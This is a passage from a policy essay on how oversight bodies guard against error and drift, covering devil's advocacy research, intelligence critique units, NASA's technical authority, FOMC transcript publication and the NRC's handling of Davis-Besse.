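Most experiments on devil's advocacy use a short business exercise. In *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, for example, people wrote strategies and recommendations for a company described in a case. Some received only an expert's analysis. Others also received either a devil's advocate's critique of it or a "dialectical inquiry", which presents a rival plan based on opposite assumptions. The material came in writing or on videotape.

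Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis combined the results of experiments like this one. On average, people did better with a devil's advocate's critique than with the expert's advice alone, but dialectical inquiry had no reliable advantage. Valacich and Schwenk gave a more favourable summary in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, saying that both techniques improved group performance. These gains are differences in scores on short exercises, so they don't show how many disasters either technique would prevent. The participants also had no careers at stake and no earlier decisions to defend.

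The psychologist Charlan Nemeth asked whether it matters if a dissenter is sincere. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) includes her description of an early experiment in which groups of four considered how much compensation an injured person should get. Each participant learned that two of the others also preferred a low sum. The third, person B, either agreed or argued for a high sum. Some participants believed B was sincere, while others knew that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. The experimenters had scripted B's arguments, so they were identical in both cases.

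In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a devil's advocate mainly produced thoughts that supported their original view. A guardian body could likewise become more confident in a mistake after a ritual challenge.

One possible explanation was that participants in the first experiment did not know what the devil's advocate really believed. Nemeth and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose true opinion was unknown, one who agreed with the assigned position, and one who disagreed with it. This time they counted and graded the solutions that participants proposed. A sincere dissenter produced better results than any of the three devil's advocates.

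These findings are compatible with Schwenk's, because he mostly compared devil's advocacy with no dissent. An assigned critic may be better than none but worse than a colleague who really disagrees. However, managers can't produce sincere dissenters on demand, and people who fear for their jobs may stay silent. One solution is to employ professional critics but let them choose their targets. Claver, in *The Devil’s Advocate within Dutch Military Intelligence*, regards a genuine critique that follows a thorough investigation as authentic dissent. On that view, a paid critic can be sincere if nobody requires them to object.

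### The promoter of the faith

The original devil's advocate was a Catholic official, the promoter of the faith, who argued against candidates for sainthood. Time's *The Long Road to Sainthood* describes the older procedure, in which a "postulator" gathered evidence for a candidate and the promoter challenged it. The candidate's side had to answer his objections before the case could advance.

John Paul II (1983), in *Divinus Perfectionis Magister*, kept the office of promoter but changed its duties. The promoter still studies disputed theological questions and submits written conclusions before the theologians meet to judge a case. He now also chairs that meeting, votes in it and reports the result to the cardinals and bishops. Nobody in the new procedure has the sole job of arguing against the candidate.

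The Church then named saints much faster. Barro and McCleary (2017), in *Protestant Competition is Good for Saints*, counted the people each pope beatified (the first stage) and canonised (the second). They left out martyrs, whom popes often canonise in large groups.

| Pope | Beatified per year | Canonised per year |
|---|---|---|
| Pius XII (1939–1958) | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| John XXIII (1958–1963) | 1.3 | 2.2 |
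| Paul VI (1963–1978) | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| John Paul II (1978–2005) | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Benedict XVI (2005–2013) | 11.7 | 5.3 |
| Francis (2013–2016 only) | 9.2 | 8.7 |

The devil's advocate may not have been what held candidates back, because the 1983 reforms made other changes at the same time. They cut the number of miracles a candidate needed from at least two before beatification and two more before canonisation to one at each stage. They also put local bishops in charge of the inquiries and ended the 50-year wait after a candidate's death.

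The change to the miracle rule could explain the whole increase. If supporters had a one in four chance of getting each required miracle verified, independently of the others, a candidate's chance of passing the first stage would rise fourfold, from 1 in 16 under the old rule to 1 in 4 under the new one. The chance of passing both stages would rise sixteenfold, from 1 in 256 to 1 in 16. The true chance of verification is unknown, but no plausible figure would make the effect small.

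The popes' own aims also mattered. After allowing for factors such as the Catholic population and the length of each reign, Barro and McCleary found that John Paul II beatified people at seven times the norm for earlier popes and canonised them at four times the norm. Benedict, who worked under the same rules, beatified at four times the earlier norm but canonised within it. The difference suggests that part of the rise came from John Paul's enthusiasm. Competition with Protestant churches also raised beatifications, but by 50% at most.

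No pope changed the promoter's role without changing other things at the same time, so it is impossible to tell from the Catholic record what the role contributed. It is also unclear whether the rise in canonisations was drift, because the pope was entitled to relax the standard and did so openly.

### Military intelligence after 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973, after Israeli and American intelligence analysts had judged war unlikely. Israel and the United States both looked to devil's advocates as a remedy.

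Marchio (2023) traces the American attempt in *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*. Three weeks after the war began, William Colby, the director of central intelligence, wrote that analysts needed an "automatic challenge" to their consensus. His staff tried out a devil's advocate at a meeting of China specialists and spent most of 1974 on a proposal, based largely on interviews with the managers whose work the new critic would challenge. The managers preferred to settle disagreements among themselves and were most willing to accept the versions of the plan least likely to have any effect. One asked what policymakers were supposed to do with a contrary view that nobody had reason to believe. The plan never took effect, though Marchio thinks its lessons helped later efforts, such as the unit the CIA created after the attacks of September 2001.

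Israel created a unit that contradicts the assessments of its intelligence research branch. Israelis nickname the unit Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase for the view that the opposite is true. According to the magazine Al Majalla, it has access to the same intelligence as the research branch.

Accounts of the unit's influence differ. Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Devil's Advocacy and Cyber Security* says its contrary opinions had an impact in several cases. Al Majalla claims that senior officials stopped listening because the unit's assessments rarely proved correct. The fullest history is a 2023 book by David Sternberg, David Siman-Tov and Doron Matza, which INSS's *Intelligence Supervision* reviews. They found that the unit was effective when the head of military intelligence trusted its leader, and much less so otherwise. They had access to internal documents, but the head of military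 intelligence wrote the introduction and gave them a prize, so the book is close to an official history.

In September 2023 the IDF's Devil's Advocate Unit challenged the belief that Hamas wanted quiet in Gaza. Its chief argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel was moving closer to Saudi Arabia and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering. He wrote to senior military and political leaders on 21 and 26 September and made the case at two meetings, one attended by the head of military intelligence. Hamas attacked on 7 October. This account comes from The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. It relies on a letter the officer wrote two months after the attack, but the written warnings have specific dates and went to many recipients.

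The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel’s October 7 Intelligence Failures* describes the unit as having shrunk to a handful of staff by then, and argues that senior officials had come to accept Hamas's supposed restraint without question. Junior staff had also warned them. Lawfare reports that a non-commissioned officer sent three warnings over six months about Hamas exercises simulating raids on Israeli communities. IDA, an American defence research institute, found that numerous junior analysts and border sentries had raised the alarm.

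The unit's chief based a warning on reasoning about Hamas's motives, and the junior staff based theirs on having seen Hamas train. The warnings would have been more persuasive together, but nobody with authority was responsible for combining them. General incompetence seems an unlikely explanation, since the Hoover Institution's *Who Should Provide Strategic Warning to Israel* (2025) credits the same intelligence services with a crucial part in Israel's later military successes.

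### Why a useful critic is usually wrong

Al Majalla sees the unit's failure as inevitable, because a unit that always contradicts a good intelligence service will nearly always be wrong. Any critic who must object to everything would have the same problem, because listeners learn nothing from an objection that would be made whatever the evidence.

An objection is more informative when the critic chooses whether to object. Suppose that 5% of a body's conclusions are wrong, and that the critic objects to 60% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. The critic then objects to 12.5% of all conclusions, of which 3 percentage points are wrong conclusions and 9.5 are right ones. A conclusion that draws an objection therefore has a 24% chance of being wrong (3/12.5), compared with 5% for conclusions overall.

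Each objection from this critic should raise the chief's estimate of the risk from 5% to 24%, even though the critic is wrong three times out of four. A chief who only kept count of the mistakes would soon stop listening. Suppose a missed danger would cost $100 million and a precaution against it costs $10 million. At a 5% risk, the expected loss is $5 million, so the precaution isn't worth taking. At 24%, the expected loss is $24 million, so the chief should take the precaution even while thinking the critic is probably wrong.

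Claver warns of "contrarian fatigue", which sets in when colleagues tire of constant objections. Long periods without a disaster probably make it worse, because attention to the danger fades. According to The Forge's *Farewell US Army’s Red Team, Long Live Red Teaming*, the US Army removed the red team posts from its divisions in September 2025, after shifting its attention from counterinsurgency to large conventional battles.

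### Testers at the airport

A testing team avoids part of this problem, because a fake bomb that gets through a checkpoint is harder to dismiss than an argument. After the 1988 bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, the Federal Aviation Administration formed a small team to test airport security covertly. Bogdan Dzakovic, one of its leaders, told the 9/11 Commission that the testers had got through up to 90% of the time.

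According to Dzakovic, managers told the team not to write up some results or retest airports that had done especially badly, and began warning airports that the testers were coming. A federal investigation of his complaint concluded that the agency had badly mismanaged the team, but did not confirm that anyone had deliberately suppressed the findings. Better screening might not have stopped the hijackers in 2001, because the rules at the time allowed passengers to carry short knives. The case is therefore better evidence that managers can ignore clear test results than that acting on those results would have prevented the attacks.

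In 2015 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general sent undercover testers through checkpoints with mock weapons and explosives. That June, ABC News reported that Transportation Security Administration screeners had missed the items in 67 of 70 tests. The department immediately replaced the agency's acting head and ordered retraining and further covert tests.

In 2017 ABC News reported a failure rate of about 80% in another round of tests. Catching three items in 70 is consistent with a true detection rate of about 1 to 12%, so a detection rate of about 20% two years later is probably a real improvement, though still a poor result, if the tests were equally hard. However, testers choose methods they expect to work, so these figures do not measure how often screeners would miss an ordinary passenger's gun.

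The earlier team embarrassed the agency it reported to by exposing flaws in its security programme. The 2015 testers worked for an inspector general outside the screening agency, and a leak made their results public. Either difference could explain why managers reacted so quickly the second time, as could the memory of the 2001 attacks.

### NASA's technical authority

When the space shuttle Columbia took off in January 2003, a piece of foam hit its wing. Engineers asked for pictures of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not pursue them. The shuttle broke apart on its return, killing all seven astronauts.

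The accident investigation board found that managers had in effect required engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when the managers should have required proof that it was safe. It recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the safety requirements and approve every exception to them. The authority would have no responsibility for cost or schedule, and NASA headquarters, not the shuttle programme, would fund it.

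An outside task group accepted NASA's plan for the authority in 2005, but seven of the group's members added a separate statement criticising lax engineering and the pressure of unrealistic launch dates. Michael Griffin, who became NASA's head that year, then moved much of the authority from headquarters to the engineering departments of NASA's centres. Engineers there are closer to the work, but also to the managers whose projects they may have to delay.

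The new arrangement faced a public test in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and head of safety both formally recorded a "no-go" for the next shuttle launch because foam could again break off the fuel tank. Griffin overruled them. He accepted a risk to the shuttle but not to its crew, who could shelter in the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The two officials did not appeal, and the flight in July succeeded.

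Griffin, the most senior person in the agency, had to hear the objection and take responsibility for rejecting it, whereas in 2003 the engineers' concerns never got past the middle ranks. One safe flight doesn't prove that he was right. In August 2024 NASA decided to bring Boeing's Starliner capsule home without its two astronauts because it doubted the thrusters, although Boeing considered the capsule safe. That decision is consistent with a change in culture after Columbia, but it doesn't show how much of the change came from the technical authority.

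### Team B

In 1976 critics of the CIA believed that its analysts were underestimating the Soviet Union, as they had underestimated its missile numbers in the 1960s. George H. W. Bush, then the agency's director, let three panels of outsiders write rival assessments from the same secret evidence. The name Team B usually refers to the panel on Soviet aims. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian, led that panel, and its members already favoured a harder line towards Moscow. One of them was Daniel Graham, the general who had proposed devil's advocates to Colby in 1974.

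The panel concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking military superiority and preparing to fight and win a nuclear war. Some of its reasoning could not be proved wrong. When it found no sign of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines, it suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one. It expected them to have about 500 of the new Backfire bombers by 1984, but they had fewer than half that many. The Senate's intelligence committee criticised the panel in 1978 for representing only part of the range of informed opinion.

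Team B's members believed what they argued, unlike Nemeth's devil's advocates. Sincere dissent led her participants to think more widely, but a sincere dissenter can still be wrong. Team B also had readers who wanted its conclusion, and its findings leaked to the press within weeks. A principal who chooses the critics can use them to push a body away from its mission while appearing to correct it.

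A mixed panel would have reduced this danger, as would a second team of outsiders arguing that the CIA was overestimating the threat. Bush's exercise tested only whether the CIA was underestimating it, so it was likely to push the official estimate upward whichever side was right.

### What makes an objection count

Access to senior people is not enough. Israel's unit had it in September 2023, but there was no rule about what had to happen next. Such a rule matters because, as with sunset clauses, the default determines who has to make the effort. Israel's policy continued unless a leader chose to change it, while NASA could not launch in 2006 until Griffin had dealt with two recorded objections.

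A full veto would block many sound decisions in a body that makes many decisions. The critic in the numerical example would block 12.5% of all decisions, and about three-quarters of the blocked decisions would be sound. Vetoes therefore suit narrow questions where waiting is usually safer, such as whether to allow an exception to a written safety limit.

For broader judgments, a rule could require the head of the body to answer each objection in writing within a fixed time, name the evidence that would change their mind, and send a copy to an outside overseer. That would be manageable for one conclusion in eight. The rule could also require a cheap precaution whenever the head rejects an objection, such as an extra inspection or a new test by different staff, so that the critics would still affect what the body does.

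## Publishing deliberations

When the head of a guardian body must answer an internal critic in writing, the only readers may be the critic and an outside overseer. Publication adds legislators, journalists, rival experts and future employers. Officials who expect this wider audience may prepare more carefully, because a weak argument would embarrass them. But they may also say what they think the audience will approve of, which makes their discussion less likely to uncover mistakes.

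### What a body can publish, and when

| What the body publishes | What outsiders learn | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The decision and its reasons | What the body did and how it defends it | Most central banks, on the day of the decision |
| Named votes | Who still disagreed at the end | The Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee, in its announcements since 2002 |
| Minutes | The main arguments, usually without names | The same committee, after three weeks; the European Central Bank before 2015, after 30 years |
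| A transcript | Who said what | The Federal Reserve's committee, after five years |
| The meeting itself | Everything said in the room, at once | Japan's nuclear regulator since 2012 |

Live publication lets firms, campaigners and politicians put pressure on officials before a decision is final. A record published five years later comes too late for that, so Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, expect it to work mainly through officials' concern for their reputations.

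That concern can have two opposite effects. Under the discipline effect, officials study harder before a meeting because outsiders will eventually judge what they said. Under the conformity effect, they avoid standing out, since a shared mistake is less embarrassing than one made alone. Officials who are sure of their own ability may instead exaggerate their differences with colleagues to look clever. These effects should be strongest among newcomers, because outsiders have not yet made up their minds about them.

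### When watching an expert makes the advice worse

*The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) shows that an employer can be worse off for knowing more about what an expert employee does. In its model, the employer gains from seeing the consequences of the expert's choice but can lose from seeing the choice itself.

His numerical example can describe a legislature that relies on an expert to say whether a reactor design has a dangerous flaw. Half of all designs have one. Half of all experts are skilled, but no expert knows whether they are skilled. Skilled experts detect every flaw but raise a false alarm on half of the sound designs. Unskilled experts do no better than a coin toss. All experts, skilled or not, want to be thought skilled.

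An expert who reports honestly is right 3/4 of the time on flawed designs and half the time on sound ones, or 5/8 of the time overall. Suppose the legislature trusts the reports to be honest, reads each one and later learns the truth about the design. It would then estimate the chance that the expert is skilled as follows:

| The expert reported | The design was flawed | The design was sound |
|---|---|---|
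| A flaw | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| No flaw | 0 | 1/2 |

An expert never looks worse for reporting a flaw than for reporting none, and looks much better if the design turns out to be flawed. An expert who finds no flaw will therefore report one. Since every report is then the same, the legislature learns nothing from them, and the experts are right only half the time.

Now suppose the legislature learns only whether the advice was right. It would put the chance that the expert is skilled at 3/5 after a success and 1/3 after a failure. The expert does best by being right as often as possible, which means reporting honestly, and the success rate returns to 5/8.

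Experts in this example raise too many alarms, but the error could go the other way. If skilled experts stood out by recognising sound designs, every expert would approve every design. The problem disappears if skill shows clearly enough in judging both sound and flawed designs. Prat calculated that experts still report honestly if the skilled ones raise false alarms on no more than a quarter of sound designs. Publishing the reports then helps the legislature identify the skilled experts.

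In this model, only the fear of being proved wrong restrains conformity. Revealing a choice is therefore riskier for a principal when outsiders are less likely to learn its consequences. This is awkward for guardian bodies, because nobody may know for decades whether a nuclear regulator was right to approve a design.

According to *Costly transparency*, publishing the consequences of decisions can also do harm if one kind of error is much worse than the other. Suppose an expert believes that a design has a 20% chance of being flawed, and that missing a flaw does ten times as much harm as a false alarm. If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm, the expected harm is 2 from silence and 0.8 from an alarm, so the expert should raise the alarm. But silence will be right 80% of the time, so an expert whose reputation depends on being right will again be too lenient and stay silent.

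### The transcripts that nobody expected

The best evidence comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, whose members set American interest rates. From the mid-1970s, Federal Reserve staff taped its meetings to help them write the minutes. The staff then erased the tapes, as members believed, but first typed out a nearly complete transcript and kept a copy.

In 1993 Henry Gonzalez, who chaired the House banking committee, pressed the Federal Reserve to be more open. During a conference call on 15 October, most members of the Federal Open Market Committee learned that transcripts of their meetings existed. Alan Greenspan, the Federal Reserve's chair, had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". The Federal Reserve soon agreed to release the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and in February 1995 it formally extended the policy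 to future meetings.

Researchers could therefore compare what members said when they thought their words were private with what they said once they expected publication. No problem with the committee's debates had prompted the change, which makes the comparison more convincing than most.

Votes on the Federal Open Market Committee understate how often its members disagree. Meade (2005) read the transcripts for 1989 to 1997 and recorded whether each member wanted a higher or lower rate than Greenspan proposed. Members voiced disagreement about 30% of the time but voted against the decision only about 7.5% of the time. She cited a similar gap at the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s, where justices disagreed in 40% of cases in private but in only 9% of published decisions.

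Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used these records to test for conformity and found that members became less willing to voice disagreement with Greenspan's proposals after 1993. An earlier draft (Meade and Stasavage 2004) reported this effect in opinions on both the current interest rate and the committee's stated leaning towards future changes. Their before-and-after comparison could not fully separate the effect of publication from that of other changes in those years, such as those in the economy.

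### Better prepared, less talkative

Hansen and colleagues compared members with one another and with their earlier selves. They followed the 19 people who were on the committee in October 1993, from four years before the discovery to four years after it. A computer program grouped the members' words into 40 topics by which ones tended to occur together.

They analysed two parts of each meeting separately. Members first describe the economy, drawing on weeks of preparation. They then debate interest rates, responding to the chair's proposal and to one another. Discipline should therefore matter more in the first part, and conformity in the second.

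| Change after the discovery | All members, economy | All members, interest rates | Newer members, economy | Newer members, interest rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words spoken | +9.5% (uncertain) | +30% | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Separate statements | No clear change | −16% | No clear difference | −34% |
| Questions | No clear change | −29% | No clear difference | −52% |
| Numbers quoted | +53% | +45% | +48% | +78% |

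The columns for newer members show how much more their behaviour changed than that of colleagues with 20 more years in the Federal Reserve system, as a percentage of the average before the discovery. This difference is a better test of whether reputation was the cause than the overall change, because something that affects everyone in a meeting equally cannot explain why newcomers reacted more strongly. For example, editors began to tidy the transcripts lightly after 1993, which could have removed short interjections and lowered the overall count of statements.

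Newer members arrived better prepared, quoting more figures and covering topics in their accounts of the economy that their colleagues had neglected. They took less part in the debate on interest rates, where they asked fewer questions, made fewer but longer statements and kept to a narrower set of topics. They also became 3.5% more likely to agree with Greenspan, as estimated with a model that predicts agreement from a member's choice of topics.

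The evidence that newcomers dissented less is weaker than the evidence that they participated less in the debate. When Hansen and colleagues used Meade's direct record of dissent instead of the model's prediction, they found no significant difference between newer and longer-serving members. The predicted difference also lost statistical significance when they used 70 topics instead of 40.

Another possibility is that the real argument moved to private conversations before the meeting. Laurence Meyer, a Federal Reserve governor from 1996, wrote that the chair used to visit each governor the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. Governors work in the same buildings as the chair, while the presidents of the regional Reserve Banks work elsewhere and have fewer chances to talk with him privately. The main results became stronger when Hansen and colleagues left out the governors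 other than Greenspan, so private visits to governors are unlikely to explain the results.

### Did the committee learn more or less?

To test whether better preparation had added more information to meetings than conformity had removed, Hansen and colleagues measured influence, meaning how much the topics one member raised reappeared in what others said later. After the discovery, newer members' influence on the next meeting's debate rose by 0.8 to 5.5% relative to veterans', depending on how similarity was measured. Their influence on Greenspan rose by 1.6 to 12.4%. Hansen and colleagues concluded that the effect of better preparation had outweighed that of conformity.

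As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis with a false discovery date, October 1990, when nothing had happened. Newcomers' use of numbers when discussing the economy appeared to rise by 47.5%, almost exactly as much as after the real discovery. Newcomers' influence within the same meeting also appeared to rise by about as much as it did after 1993. None of these false effects was statistically significant, and the test covered fewer meetings, but the size of the effects suggests that some of the real estimates may be partly noise. The results for influence on the next meeting hold up better, because the false date produced almost no effect on the committee as a whole.

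Members can also influence what a committee discusses without improving its decisions, for example by drawing attention to the wrong subject. Hansen and colleagues do not claim that American monetary policy improved. Greenspan largely decided what the committee did. The University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) reports that the chair's preferred change in policy passes almost one-for-one into the committee's decision, while other members' preferences have only a weak effect. Publication could therefore change the debate considerably while leaving most decisions the same.

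### Who is watching

Researchers can count wrong decisions in laboratory experiments. Hansen and colleagues cite an experiment by Sebastian Fehrler and Niall Hughes as evidence of conformity. Fehrler and Hughes modelled committees whose members hold separate information and want to appear competent. They compared complete secrecy, publishing only the votes, and publishing both the votes and the discussion.

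In one model of committee decisions, members share what they know and follow the combined evidence as long as the discussion stays private, even if their votes are public. If outsiders can also read the discussion, members who change their minds between the debate and the vote are in effect admitting that their first opinion was poor, so they vote for their original view even when they think it is wrong. Participants in the laboratory shared more information than the model predicted, but publishing the discussion still made committees worse at combining it.

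The audience in such experiments wants good decisions. *The Adverse Effects of Sunshine* (Edmund Malesky, Paul Schuler and Anh Tran, 2012) reports an experiment in which the audience had other priorities. An online newspaper published profiles of randomly chosen delegates to Vietnam's National Assembly, with records of the questions they had asked ministers.

The publicity had no clear effect on average. But in provinces where high internet use made the publicity more intense, delegates took less part in questioning and were less likely to return to the assembly. In a one-party state, delegates' careers depend more on the party than on voters, and party officials can also use a record of awkward questions.

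A regulator in a democracy has a different kind of principal, but the same reasoning applies if that principal can dismiss members at will. When commissioners were protected from removal, they could warn Congress and the public by publishing a dissent, at little risk to themselves. Since the Supreme Court's ruling on the FTC, a published dissent may also help the president identify whom to dismiss. Publishing named votes is therefore safest where members have secure terms.

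### Commissioners who stopped meeting

The Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976 requires most American commissions to announce their meetings in advance and hold them in public, with exceptions for matters such as trade secrets. It applies whenever a group of members large enough to make a decision discusses the agency's business. For example, if a five-seat commission can act with three members, no three members may discuss a case in private.

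Many commissioners responded by meeting less. They sent aides to negotiate with one another's offices and voted in writing on papers that staff circulated. When they met in public, they had often settled the outcome beforehand. In 1995 a committee of the Administrative Conference of the United States, which studies how federal agencies work, concluded that the law had weakened collective decision-making.

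Two members can still talk privately, but this is less efficient than a meeting. Five commissioners would need ten separate conversations for every pair to talk, and an objection raised in one might never reach the other members. On a commission that has shrunk to three members, where two are enough to act, no two may discuss a case privately. Decisions then depend more on staff, and on the chair if the chair directs the staff.

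The Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee is not subject to the act. It follows similar rules voluntarily but keeps its meetings closed, which may be one reason its members still hold real discussions in them.

Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority is unusually open for a safety regulator. Since it replaced the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency in 2012, its commissioners have held their regular meetings in public and streamed them online. Anyone can watch them question staff about a reactor's defences, an opportunity that would have been valuable before the Fukushima accident.

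It is hard to tell how much the open meetings have contributed to stricter supervision, because Japan also took its regulator out of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, rewrote the safety rules and appointed new leaders. One useful measure would be how often commissioners change a staff proposal during an open meeting. If they almost never do, they are probably making their decisions elsewhere.

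### Publication and drift

Most of this research concerns the quality of decisions, and its results do not apply directly to mission drift. The experts in Prat's model and the committee members in the laboratory experiments care about their reputations, but none of them wants to favour an industry, and secrecy protects an official who does.

In the earlier example, an official who hopes for a job in industry gains from leniency because the chance of detection is only 10%. If published records raised that chance to 14%, the expected penalty would rise to $210,000, slightly more than leniency is worth to the official.

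Publishing transcripts of meetings would probably do little to help detect officials who favor a future employer, because nobody admits this in front of colleagues. A rival expert would learn more from the written reasons for each decision and the evidence behind them, especially if similar firms received different treatment. Publishing a log of officials' meetings with firms and politicians could reveal pressure in time to resist it. Researchers had to reconstruct Nixon's contacts with the Federal Reserve from archives, long after it was too late to do so.

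Publication is less useful against fading attention, since somebody has to read what a body publishes. If a reactor has never failed, the company that owns it may be the only one to read thousands of pages about it. Paying an outside group to examine a sample of decisions each year would partly solve this.

### Which records to open

The Bank of England found a way to publish some of its discussions while keeping others private. Kevin Warsh, a former Federal Reserve governor, reviewed its practice in 2014. At that time the Bank's interest-rate committee met for two days each month. On the first day members held an open-ended debate about the economy, and on the second they read out prepared statements explaining their positions.

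In August 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day after eight years, but not those of the first. Hansen and colleagues regard this as a good use of their findings. Members read out prepared statements on the second day, so publication is unlikely to stifle discussion, and it gives them a reason to base their statements on sound evidence. Publishing transcripts of the first day could discourage members from trying out unfinished ideas.

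The evidence therefore favours prompt publication of decisions and reasons, and of named votes where members are secure in their posts. Public votes do not prevent open disagreement. According to Meade, members of the Bank's committee voted against the majority about 17% of the time in the years after mid-1998, more than twice the Federal Reserve's rate, though both institutions published their votes. Prepared statements can follow, after a delay if they contain sensitive information. A rule that opens every discussion among commissioners is the hardest to justify, because it may leave them with little to discuss in public.

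If the first day is private, an industry's assumptions may go unchallenged without any outsider noticing. A body could record that day's discussion and let its inspector general read the record without publishing it. Members would need to trust this arrangement, but the Federal Reserve's experience gives them little reason to. Its members spoke freely before 1993 because they believed that no record would survive, and Congress then obtained the release of everything they had said. The law should therefore guarantee confidentiality until a set date.

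## Several devices in one body: the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission

Founders seldom rely on a single device. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American nuclear plants, has six, so its history can show whether the devices make up for one another's weaknesses.

The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, had to both promote and regulate nuclear power. By the early 1970s many critics believed it was favoring promotion over regulation. Congress split the agency in 1974, giving the regulatory work to the NRC and the research and promotion to a body that later became part of the Energy Department. Japan kept both jobs in one ministry until after the Fukushima accident.

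| Device | Terms at the NRC |
|---|---|
| Staggered terms | Five commissioners serve five-year terms, one of which ends each June. No more than three may belong to one party, and the statute allows removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance |
| Industry fees | Licensees cover most of the budget |
| Second examiner | The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which has up to 15 outside experts, reviews applications and advises the commissioners |
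| Inspector general | The president appoints the inspector general with the Senate's consent |
| Protected dissent | Staff can refuse to endorse a document and attach their reasons, or file a "differing professional opinion", which a panel reviews and a senior manager must answer |
| Open meetings | The Sunshine Act applies to the commissioners |

The fees protect taxpayers more than they protect the NRC. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), they covered 87% of that year's budget ($546 million of $626 million), but Congress still voted on the total.

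### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a pineapple-sized cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid, which operators add to the cooling water, had leaked through cracked tubes and eaten away six inches of steel over several years. Only a thin stainless-steel lining still held the water in. The lining was not designed to withstand the water's pressure, and it had begun to bulge and crack. If it had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted.

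The NRC had missed a chance to find the damage earlier. In August 2001, after dangerous cracks were found in similar tubes at another plant, the NRC asked the most susceptible plants to inspect theirs by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. An inspection required shutting down the reactor, and the owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a refuelling stop at the end of March. NRC staff drafted a shutdown order but accepted a mid-February shutdown instead.

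The formal dissent route did not help because the experts at headquarters all agreed that the delay was safe. They did not know that NRC inspectors at the plant had seen a report of corrosion in 2000, failed to recognise its importance and never passed it on. A devil's advocate at headquarters would have lacked the same information.

In December 2002 the NRC's inspector general, Hubert Bell, reported that a wish to save FirstEnergy money had largely driven the decision. He also found that staff had come to demand absolute proof of danger before closing a plant, the same reversal of the burden of proof that investigators later found at NASA. The NRC's chairman replied in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (Meserve 2003) that all five commissioners considered four of the five findings "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". He said that the cracks were within the range staff had predicted,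 and that it was unfair to judge staff by corrosion they had not known about. He conceded only that staff should have recorded their reasons sooner and made sure they understood FirstEnergy's interim precautions.

Meserve had a good point about hindsight, but GAO found a problem that did not depend on hindsight. Three outside nuclear engineers examined the risk estimate behind the decision and concluded that it was too low, yet even that estimate exceeded the risk the NRC generally accepted. This is better evidence of leniency than Bell's claim about motive, because it compares the decision with the agency's own standard.

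NRC's *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident* lists the changes that followed, including better inspections, more training and a reorganised system for learning from events at other plants. Many companies also installed new vessel lids made of more crack-resistant alloys. But most of these changes came from the 51 recommendations of an internal task force that reported three months before Bell, so the inspector general deserves only a small share of the credit.

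The NRC's staff responded more favorably to Bell's second report, on the warnings that inspectors missed in 2000. Writing for the staff, Collins (2004) admitted an "institutional failure" in *Response to Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry Case No. 03-02S* and listed corrections for each finding, all linked to the task force's recommendations. Bell (2004) objected in *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry* that these corrections dealt with boric acid and largely failed to address the underlying problem of poor communication between inspectors, regional managers and headquarters.

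GAO had a similar complaint. The NRC rejected its advice to write specific guidance on when to shut a plant down and to develop a way of spotting early signs that a plant's safety was deteriorating. The NRC later changed how it reviews companies' safety culture, which partly addresses the second recommendation. In the years after the discovery, outside scrutiny led to repair of the particular fault much more readily than to changes in the habits that had hidden it.

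### The case that the NRC had become too slow

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). It points out that the United States authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were later completed, and that the NRC has authorised far fewer since, of which only two have entered commercial operation. The order argues that charging applicants by the hour rewards slow reviews, and that the NRC guards against trivial radiation risks while ignoring the harm done by the fuels that replace nuclear power.

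Industry leaders agreed. The head of Constellation, the largest American nuclear operator, complained of having to answer "silly questions", according to NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*. Criticism had also come from Congress, where members of both parties used the ADVANCE Act of 2024 to tell the NRC to regulate efficiently and not to limit the benefits of nuclear power unnecessarily.

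The regulator is less to blame than the small number of reactors suggests, because high construction costs and cheap natural gas also discouraged companies from building them. But needless delay does harm, and a regulator that rejects or wears out every applicant has failed at part of its job.

The order gave the NRC nine months to propose a complete revision of its rules and 18 months, until 23 November 2026, to finish it. The NRC must decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and on applications to keep running existing reactors within 12. Caps on hourly fees enforce these limits. For example, if a review costs $500,000 a month and takes 24 months, a cap set at 18 months' work would stop the NRC from billing the applicant for the last $3 million. The FDA's experience with drug deadlines suggests that approvals may bunch up just before the limit.

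### New leaders and fewer staff

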